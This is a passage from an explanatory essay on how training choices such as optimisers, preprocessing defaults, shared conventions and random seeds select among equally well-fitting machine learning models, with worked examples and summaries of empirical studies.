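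She might appeal to experience, since small weights have worked well on many earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the no-free-lunch count applies again one level up, where each earlier problem is a single example whose label is the whole function that solved it. However many of these examples she has seen, every function is still possible for the next problem, and the same number of possible continuations leads to each. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. In one example, each creature in a population is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and survives a day only if its function returns the number it receives. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those numbers. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a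 new number on the fourth day.

This shows that experience cannot be the ultimate foundation for a bias, but it is much less damaging to ordinary practice. A developer who has reason to think that a new hospital's patients resemble the old one's can use her track record, and she can look for evidence about that resemblance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour this local approach, in which each inference depends on specific assumptions about its subject instead of a general principle that nature is uniform. They concede that it leaves the regress of reasons in place.

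### Objections to simplicity as a guide

Simplicity is the usual general reason given for preferring one model that fits the data over another, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the models. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a third function, which rounds a number down to the nearest ten. It is complicated when written as a polynomial in x, but if the inputs are the tens digit and the units digit, it is just ten times the tens digit. That is shorter than f₁, which also needs the units digit. Likewise, a language with a built-in symbol for f₂ would make f₂ shorter than f₁. They point out that one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity by giving the shortest codes to whatever one favours.

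Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, discusses the best-known version of this problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things observed before some future date and to blue things not observed before then. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Scorzato adds that a scientist can reduce any theory to the single assumption Ξ = 0 by defining Ξ to stand for everything the theory claims to be zero.

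His solution requires a theory to list quantities that people can measure directly, with a central value and a margin of error. The theory's complexity is that of its shortest formulation in these terms. Ξ generally fails this requirement. The restriction excludes artificial languages, but a machine learning developer often has several legitimate ones. Centimetres and millimetres are equally measurable, and switching between them changed the minimum-norm model's prediction from 2 to 2.99.

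The simplest model can also be wrong by everyone's standards, like the two-sensor model that used only one sensor and failed when it broke.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. They start from Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs in a mixture that gives shorter programs more weight. They measure errors in bits. If a prediction gave probability P to what actually happened, its error is log₂(1/P) bits, so treating an outcome as a coin toss gives an error of one bit. If a program has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total error on a data sequence of any length exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the difference is at most 20 bits.

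They then give the programs access to everything the learner already has, such as its software and the contents of the web, so a long program counts as short if a brief command can download it. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can beat this mixture only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. For example, a predictor with the test answers written into it would beat the mixture, but nobody could have built it without the answers. On this account, a developer may prefer f₁ to f₂ because she could have written down f₁ after seeing one example but would need all three to single out f₂.

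This is a better defence of a bias than a record of past success, because it doesn't assume that the next problem resembles earlier ones. But it compares the mixture only with realistic alternatives, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that all of them might predict badly. No computer can run the full mixture, but Ebtekar and colleagues cite signs that modern networks tend towards short programs. These include a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that random weights in a wide network disproportionately often produce functions that a much narrower network could compute. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the tendency extends to short programs in general.

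The guarantee also applies to total loss over a whole sequence, so it allows a serious error on a rare input. A bound of 20 bits allows one prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million. Two predictors could therefore have nearly the same total loss over a million ordinary cases and still give opposite answers the first time a sensor breaks.

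## How training conventions select a model

Developers choose a few parts of a learning pipeline carefully and usually copy the rest from software defaults, earlier papers or a colleague's code. A copied setting still biases the pipeline towards some models, and if those models tie with others on the holdout set, developers cannot detect the bias from the scores.

### Optimisers, learning rates and early stopping

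The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Plain gradient descent uses each weight's gradient to set the size and direction of its change. Adam, which dates from 2014 and is the default for many language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with large gradients don't move much faster than the others.

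In the two-sensor example, the second weight's gradient is always twice as large as the first's, so gradient descent from zero moves the second weight twice as far and ends at (0.2, 0.4). Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels the factor of two, so both weights move equally and end at about (0.33, 0.33). Both models fit all the data perfectly, but for the broken-sensor input (1, 0), the gradient descent model predicts 0.2 and the Adam model predicts about 0.33. A developer who switched to Adam only to save time would change this prediction without changing the holdout score.

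The learning rate and the length of training can matter in a similar way. Many developers use early stopping, which ends training once the score on held-out data stops improving. Suppose the label is x1 + x2 plus random noise with a variance of 1, where x1 and x2 are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent learns the weight on x1 much faster because x1 varies more. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights after 50 steps are about 0.995 and 0.05, although both should be 1.

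The half-trained model's average squared error is then about 1.009, compared with 1 for a fully trained model. With 1,000 holdout examples, the standard error of that difference is about 0.006, so the developer has little reason to continue training. But if data from a new source has a second feature that varies as much as the first, the half-trained model's error is about 1.9, while the fully trained model's is still 1. Halving the learning rate has nearly the same effect as stopping after half as many steps. A schedule that shrinks the steps early in training also leaves the second weight too small.

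*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers have paid little attention to such effects. They borrowed their picture of training from convex optimisation, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Every sound method reaches the bottom, so they compared optimisers mainly by speed. A neural network's error surface has many low points, and different optimisers can end at different ones. Even a convex problem can have this ambiguity, as in the two-sensor example, where the bottom of the error surface is a line of perfect models.

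### Genetic variants and eye pressure

Preprocessing conventions can select a model before training starts. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants are strongly correlated, which makes it hard to tell which ones affect the trait. Geneticists commonly group correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. PLINK, a standard program in the field, does this automatically, keeping the variant it ranks as the best representative, called the index variant.

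D'Amour and colleagues predicted intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, for participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found 4,054 genetic variants associated with it, which PLINK grouped into 129 clusters averaging 31 variants each. They then made 1,000 sets by taking one variant from each cluster. One set contained PLINK's index variants, and they drew the other 999 at random. For each set, they trained a linear model on its variants and the participants' age, sex and body mass index.

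The training data came from 82,309 British participants. The British test set had 9,662 others, and the "non-British" test set had a further 14,898 people. The researchers counted people as British if they were close enough to the typical self-described British participant on ten summary measures of genetic variation.

On the British test set, all 1,000 models had similar errors, and the one with PLINK's index variants did slightly better than those with random representatives. On the "non-British" set, the errors varied far more, and PLINK's choice was no better than the rest. Most models still improved on predictions from age, sex and body mass index alone, but by smaller and less consistent margins. The models' rankings on the two sets were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20).

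Suppose one variant in a cluster affects eye pressure and the model uses its neighbour instead. Let r be the correlation between the two variants in the training population and s their correlation in a new population, and suppose each variant has a variance of 1 in both. The neighbour then captures a share r² of the variant's effect in the training population, but only 2rs − r² in the new one. If r is 0.97, the neighbour captures 94 per cent in training, so the British scores would be almost the same whichever variant the model used. In the new population, it captures just 22 per cent if s is 0.6, and the model would do better without it if s is 0.4.

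Sampling error may also have contributed to the low rank correlation. The British scores were so close together that it must account for some of their order, and a larger British test set might predict the other results somewhat better. However, the wide spread on the "non-British" set doesn't depend on that order. A researcher who chose among these models by their British scores would have had little control over how well her model worked for anyone else.

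### Different models with the same loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares language models with nearly identical loss. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 on one dataset. They trained the models to fill in missing words, then froze each one and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories, for which the model had received no labels.

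| Model | Loss on missing words | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with AdamW, a variant of Adam | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the best possible loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. This table and the deliberately harmful training show that models with equal loss can differ greatly, but nobody would use either by accident. The same study also varied two ordinary settings, model size and training length. Larger models with the same loss were better on later tasks by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. A developer who stopped training at that point, as is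 common, would have missed this improvement.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights shift slightly. Missing words are never fully predictable, so the gradients from small batches of text remain noisy even when the loss is as low as possible. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this noise moves stochastic gradient descent along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on later tasks. But they could get close to the lowest possible loss only on simplified text, so these results may not apply to models trained on real text.

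Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, using stochastic gradient descent, AdamW or Shampoo. In every trial, all three optimisers started from the same weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, lost less accuracy on the earlier versions than those trained with the other two. In another test, networks learned the digits two at a time. Those trained with Adam were accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap. Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

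Muon, a newer optimiser than Adam, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix and makes its updates equally strong in every independent direction of that matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) already lists it alongside Adam as an established default, but reports that a simplified version tended not to learn representations that generalise in a toy task. By contrast, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found that their image and language models coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks when trained with Muon. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks trained with Muon also recognised three-dimensional shapes, both clean and corrupted, better than those trained with Adam.

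The models that Ruan and colleagues compared were not tied. Each optimiser had the same training budget, and in the experiments on shapes Muon already performed better on clean data. Some of its advantage on corrupted data may therefore come from better training overall. Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon separates the classes by a larger margin at equal training loss, but only for a simplified one-layer problem.

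The best evidence that optimisers matter less than this comes partly from the same researchers. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, and compared the models' losses on 20,480 batches of new text from the same source. The gap between Adam and Muon stayed close to 0.07, so text that was hard for one model was about equally hard for the other. The pattern held when the researchers changed learning rates, schedules, starting weights and parts of the architecture, but not when one network was much narrower than the other. Training on academic papers or computer code instead of web text also changed which passages were hard.

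On text like the training data, the choice between these optimisers seems to matter little beyond a uniform shift in loss. But each batch contains many words, so differences on individual words may average out. The models' internal representations also grew less alike during training. The uniform shift was less clear on academic papers and code than on web text, and it never clearly appeared on random sequences of words. The optimiser could therefore still affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which a holdout test does not measure.

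### Shared conventions and shared errors

Conventions that organisations share can also lead their models to make the same mistakes, so a user who consults a second model gets less of an independent check than she expects. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 70 per cent of the time:

| How errors are related | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
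|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 49% | 3% | 94% |
| Both wrong on 20% of questions, same wrong answer on 60% of those | 60% | 12% | 83% |
| Identical answers | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real models give the same wrong answer. It used published answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each of two leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

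Comparing agreement with random guessing overstates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract even unrelated models. Differences between pairs of models are more informative about conventions. On the second leaderboard, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and coming from the same company with 6.6 points more. But the more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. This may be because they get only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong. They may also have similar training data, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that data affects the pattern of losses more than the optimiser does. If so, choosing a model from another company may not provide much independence.

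This is a problem for developers who use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They often overrated models from their own company by more.

An earlier experiment tested the effect of sharing components directly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all fail the same individual:

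H = (observed share whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail the same 0.1 per cent of people. If the observed share is 2 per cent, H, the ratio of the observed share to the expected share, is 20.

Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample from the same source. The researchers then calculated H, the rate at which every model failed the same person divided by the rate expected if the models failed independently. Error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, but H was generally higher when the models shared a sample. H was closer to 1 for racial groups than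 for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups could have missed the people whom every model failed.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. For predictions about photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity dataset. Systems built on a pretrained model shared more failures when developers trained only a new last layer than when they retrained the whole model.

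The practical consequences are disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) warns that if all employers use one algorithm, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the simulation doesn't show how many the models wrongly rejected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all.

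### What a convention's record supports

Shared conventions have also helped the field a lot. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of researchers have used ImageNet, and that the pretrained language model BERT improved results across language processing. Standard settings make comparisons easier. If every team used its own training schedule, a difference in performance between two architectures might come from the schedules. Defaults also save money. Trying five optimisers with five learning rates and three schedules takes 75 training runs, and the best of the 75 scores will probably be partly due to luck.

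A training default that many teams have used successfully has passed more tests than one developer could run. This is good evidence that training will work and that the model will score well on data like its training data, but much weaker evidence about behaviour the tests never covered.

A training method that works well in one pipeline may work less well in another. Pascanu and colleagues discuss Power-propagation, a method that makes small weights change slowly, so that most stay near zero and the developer can delete them. The Adam optimiser tends to even out how fast different weights change, so simply combining it with Power-propagation makes the method much less effective. A developer who chose Power-propagation to get a compact model could lose much of the benefit by keeping Adam as the default optimiser.

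Pascanu and colleagues would like developers to choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, even if those optimisers are slower. They consider the objection that people shouldn't build their own preferences into a system that could learn from data. They reply that existing methods already impose biases, "whether we are aware of them or not", so developers might as well understand them. That is a good reason to study defaults but not to abandon them, since an unfamiliar optimiser also has biases and fewer people have tested it. The most useful addition to a default's record is a test under different conditions. For PLINK's index variants, one more success on British data would be weak evidence about other populations, while a single comparison on "non-British" data showed that their advantage had disappeared.

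## How random seeds select a model

Even after a developer has fixed the data, architecture, optimiser and every other setting, training uses random numbers, and the finished model depends on them.

### What a seed fixes

The random numbers used in training usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts from the seed and calculates a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

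The pipeline takes numbers from this sequence at several points. Before training, it draws a starting value for each weight, usually from a range centred on zero. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training set), it shuffles the examples and divides them into batches. If it uses data augmentation, it randomly chooses how to alter each image, such as whether to flip it. If it uses dropout, a method for reducing overfitting, it switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step.

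If all the random draws in a training run come from one sequence, adding a layer to the network uses up extra numbers and changes every later draw. Using seed 17 in two different pipelines therefore doesn't give them the same set of draws.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can vary from run to run. Software can force a fixed order, but this often slows the computation.

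### How a small difference grows

A model with one weight can show how a tiny difference leads to a different model. Suppose the model predicts w²·x1 + w·x2, and in all the data so far x1 is 1, x2 is 0 and the label is 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit perfectly. With the loss (w² − 1)²/4, each step of gradient descent is

new w = w + η · (w − w³)

Suppose two runs with a learning rate η of 0.1 start at weights of 0.001 and −0.001. Near zero, w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies the weight by about 1.1. The weights are about 0.005 apart after 10 steps and 0.23 apart after 50. After 100 steps, they are within 1 per cent of 1 and −1. The two models agree on every example from the original source, but for the input (0, 1) one predicts 1 and the other predicts −1.

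Real networks have millions of weights, and training runs that start close together can diverge at many points. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested how small an initial difference is enough to cause this. He trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with identical seeds, but multiplied a single starting weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on an average of 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect, so hardware rounding differences could plausibly do the same.

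Earlier studies disagreed on whether starting weights or data order matters more. Jordan gave the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds and varied one seed at a time. In runs of 4 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when all three varied. In runs of 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. In the longer runs, any one source of randomness produced about as much variation as all three together. Jordan concludes that the variation comes from the sensitivity of training itself rather than from any particular source.

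That conclusion may not extend to all networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only the dropout or all three. On two image datasets, the spread of accuracy was about the same in each case. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally gave a wider spread than varying the order or the dropout. Fewer of the networks with different starting weights were close to the best one, but the ones that were close often disagreed more with one another, so the number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much they conflict.

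### Whether some seeds give better models

Seeds can change test scores enough to matter in a competition. According to Jordan, David Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found seeds whose CIFAR-10 accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points, while for most of the benchmark's history the two leading methods were less than a point apart. Jordan asked whether the higher-scoring models were better or had just done well on those particular test images.

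In one experiment, a researcher trained the same network 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time, changing only the random seed. The average test accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

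Jordan explains this by treating each image as a separate biased coin toss. Some images are easy and nearly every run gets them right, but on others the result depends on the seed. For one image, 36.2 per cent of runs were right, and for another, 60.7 per cent. If the two were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent. When errors are independent like this, the variance of the test score between runs is

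(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

Jordan proves that subtracting the coin-toss variance from the observed variance, with a tiny correction for the size of the test set, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. With the rounded figures above, the standard deviation of true accuracy is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points; Jordan's exact figure is 0.033. In 1,000 runs on ImageNet, he estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points. For ordinary image classifiers trained to completion, nearly all the variation in test scores came from the finite test set.

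The result fails when training is too short or unstable. After only 4 epochs, the CIFAR-10 networks differed in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases on the MRPC benchmark. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. Doubling the best learning rate for CIFAR-10 raised the standard deviation of the test score only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

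The formula also suggests that some seeds gave Apicella and colleagues better models than others. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letter names, their networks averaged 86.4 per cent accuracy on about 1,560 test recordings. Independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.87 points, but the observed standard deviation was 1.5. The standard deviation in true accuracy is therefore probably at least 1.2 points.

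Jordan's result is also limited to average accuracy on data like the training data. The spread in accuracy between runs was at least five times larger on drawings and other unusual images than on ordinary ImageNet images. Even on ordinary images, his CIFAR-10 runs disagreed on about 1 image in 20.

### Why two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

Error rates alone don't determine how often two networks disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the actual disagreement rate was usually close to the error rate itself, even when both networks had learned from the same data. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training examples, the results were:

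| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a developer could use this result to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data by training the model twice and counting how often the two versions' predictions differ.

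Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run, on average over runs, if the runs are collectively calibrated. Calibration here means that an answer given by a share q of all runs is correct in a share q of such cases. Suppose that 80 per cent of runs answer "yes" to each question in some group. Two random runs disagree on such a question with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent, since either run can be the one that answers "no". If the runs are calibrated, "yes" is correct for 80 per cent of the questions, and a random run gets 20 per cent of those wrong. "No" is correct for the other 20 per cent, and a random run gets 80 per cent of those wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 per cent. The same calculation works for any q, so the two rates are equal over the whole dataset.

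The error rate equals the disagreement rate across the group of questions, but not on any single question, where the disagreement rate is always 32 per cent and the error rate is either 20 or 80 per cent.

Calibration also gives a simpler formula for the variation that Jordan measured. When two equally accurate models disagree on a fraction d of n test examples, the variance of the gap between their scores is about d/n, and each model contributes half of it, d/(2n). If d equals the error rate e, the variance of a single run's score is e/(2n). Jordan proves this for yes-or-no tasks when runs barely differ in true accuracy, and the formula closely predicted the variation in 511 such tasks that he made from CIFAR-10. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 test examples, it gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The usual standard error is 0.3 points because it also includes variation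 from the random choice of test examples, which is the same for all runs.

On ImageNet, the calibration condition fails and the disagreement rate understates the error rate. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. Their average error rate was 24.1 per cent, but two networks disagreed on only 16.0 per cent of images. A developer who relied on the disagreement rate would have estimated the accuracy at 84 per cent instead of 75.9. For 30 larger networks that all started from one pretrained model, the error rate was 13.8 per cent and the disagreement rate 6.4 per cent, so the relative underestimate was even larger.

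In both cases the networks shared too many wrong answers. On average, two of the first 50 networks agreed on 84 per cent of images but were each right on only 75.9 per cent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 8.1 per cent. Some of those images may have wrong or ambiguous labels, and others may mislead any network with this architecture and training data. Starting from one pretrained model could also make runs more alike, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the first 50 networks had no shared starting point and Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained networks often satisfied the equality better than others on unfamiliar kinds of images.

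Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most wants to know the error rate. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels but think calibration may be a safe assumption for data like the training data. The ImageNet figures are evidence against assuming it even for such data. Disagreement is still useful as a warning, because if two runs differ on 16 per cent of images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, though agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

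### Seeds that lead to different rules

The disagreements between Jordan's runs were scattered over individual images. In other tasks, runs with different seeds fall into groups that follow different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models to turn statements into questions in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). For the statement "The dog will chase the cat that can run", the model has to move "will" to the front. It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (the "linear rule") or the main clause's auxiliary (the "hierarchical rule"), and both rules give the right question here.

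The hierarchical rule correctly turns "The dog that can bark will run" into "Will the dog that can bark run?", while the linear rule turns it into "Can the dog that bark will run?" Qin and colleagues kept sentences on which the rules differ out of both the training questions and the holdout set, so a model that follows either rule scores 100 per cent on the holdout set. On a separate test with only these sentences, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the linear rule scores 0.

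The training data also included statements that the model only had to repeat. Some had a clause in the middle, like "that can bark" above, and others had one at the end. Qin and colleagues varied the proportions and trained 50 models on each mixture. Models trained on mostly middle clauses usually learned the hierarchical rule, and those trained on mostly end clauses usually learned the linear one. With some mixtures, such as one with 10 per cent end clauses, the outcome depended on the seed. Runs that stabilized finished close to either 100 or 0 per cent on the separate test. Other runs swung between high and low scores on that test throughout training, while their holdout accuracy stayed steady.

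For the runs that never settled, the rule a model followed also depended on when training stopped. Such a model might produce quite different questions if it were saved after 200,000 steps than if it were saved a few thousand steps later, and the holdout score would not reveal the difference.

The average over seeds is misleading when runs split like this. If half the models score 100 per cent on the separate test and half score 0, the average is 50 per cent, a score that no model got. These were tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and the researchers designed the data so that both rules fitted it exactly. Ordinary text includes at least some sentences that distinguish the two rules, so both are less likely to fit a large language model's training data equally well. Other competing rules may still fit that data equally or almost equally well if few or no examples distinguish them.

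### Fifty pretraining runs

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model more than once, so evidence about seeds in pretraining is scarce. The largest public set of runs comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine new runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same collection of English text. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the documents. It also changed which passages appeared together, because the software joined documents before cutting them into fixed lengths.

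Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Models of the same size improved at about the same points in training, and researchers could extract similar grammatical information from their internal representations. Scores for gender bias varied more, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to unreliable tests.

The models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the first run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

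κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If models chose each of four options equally often, chance agreement would be 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5 per cent of questions.

Small models do badly on many of these questions, and on the harder benchmarks none did better than guessing. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably between two guesses, and larger models with higher accuracy can disagree on fewer questions. Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7. The researchers suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers, so the later decline need not mean that training made them less reliable.

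In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the training loss spiked, accuracy dropped sharply, and the model ended more than two standard deviations below the average for its size. Unlike the differences between models that learned different grammar rules, these failures were visible in ordinary scores, so a developer could reject both models. She would need several runs, or a good idea of what to expect, to know that the seed caused the failure. If she had trained only three of the ten, she would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing neither failed run.

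Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier warning signs in statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. The two failing runs began to look unusual long before their accuracy fell. But predicting final accuracy reliably took about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method would save little computation.

### Tuning and reporting seeds

A developer can try several seeds and keep the best model, as she would with learning rates, but this is closer to picking from finished models drawn at random than to tuning a setting. Learning rates have an order and a known effect, so a result at 0.1 is informative about 0.11. Seeds have no such order, and there is no reason to expect a lucky seed to do well again once she changes the architecture or the data.

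Whether this helps depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Let σ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs and s the standard deviation of their holdout scores. If both follow bell curves, a share σ²/s² of any lead in the holdout score is real on average. The best of 20 runs leads the average by about 1.87·s, so its expected gain in true accuracy is 1.87·σ²/s. Jordan's figures, with the sampling error for MRPC adjusted to its 407 validation examples, give the following estimates in percentage points:

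| Training task | σ | s | Average lead of the best of 20 | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 epochs | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Smaller BERT on MRPC | 0.21 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Larger BERT on MRPC | 2.08 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because results from unstable fine-tuning may not follow a bell curve. Jordan reports that Dodge and colleagues (2020) gained substantially by rerunning the larger BERT many times, and his own results support doing this for the larger model but not the smaller one. Making training more stable may work better. To do this, Mosbach and colleagues (2020) suggested raising the learning rate gradually at the start and then training for longer at a lower rate.

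Tuning the seed is legitimate if the developer scores the winner on fresh data, but it often wastes computation. It also makes a comparison of methods unfair if only one method's seed is tuned. Picking the best of 20 seeds on CIFAR-10 raises a method's reported score by about 0.28 points without making the method noticeably better. Reporting the average over several seeds avoids this problem. With five runs for each of two methods and a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.09 points, compared with 0.21 for single runs.

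More seeds reduce only the part of the error that comes from training. If the test images happen to suit one method, all its runs benefit, and even a thousand seeds would not remove that advantage. The standard deviation in a result such as 94.4 ± 0.15 per cent can also suggest that some models are better than others, but for Jordan's networks nearly all of that 0.15 is noise from the test set. Developers can also use the same runs to calculate a disagreement rate, which is how often the models conflict.

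If one run in ten learns a different rule, five runs with different seeds have a 59 per cent chance of missing it, and 50 runs have a 0.5 per cent chance. Estimating what share of runs come close to the best also takes many runs. When Apicella and colleagues did this, the typical standard error was about 10 percentage points with 10 models and 3 with 100.

### What other seeds cannot reach

Developers often explore the Rashomon set by training with extra seeds, because changing a seed takes no effort beyond the computation. Apicella and colleagues point out that this finds only the near-optimal models that the training procedure can reach. Everything else in the pipeline stays fixed, including any preference for small weights or simple functions. Ganesh and colleagues criticise much research on the Rashomon set for also fixing the dataset or model class, which leaves out decisions about collecting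 data, preparing it and evaluating models.

Pretraining narrows the range further. When every run starts from the same pretrained model, a new seed changes only the last layer's starting weights and the course of fine-tuning. Picard acknowledges that his ImageNet results probably understate the effect of the seed for this reason. Training from scratch would have shown a larger effect, but he estimated that it would take 50 to 100 times as much computation.

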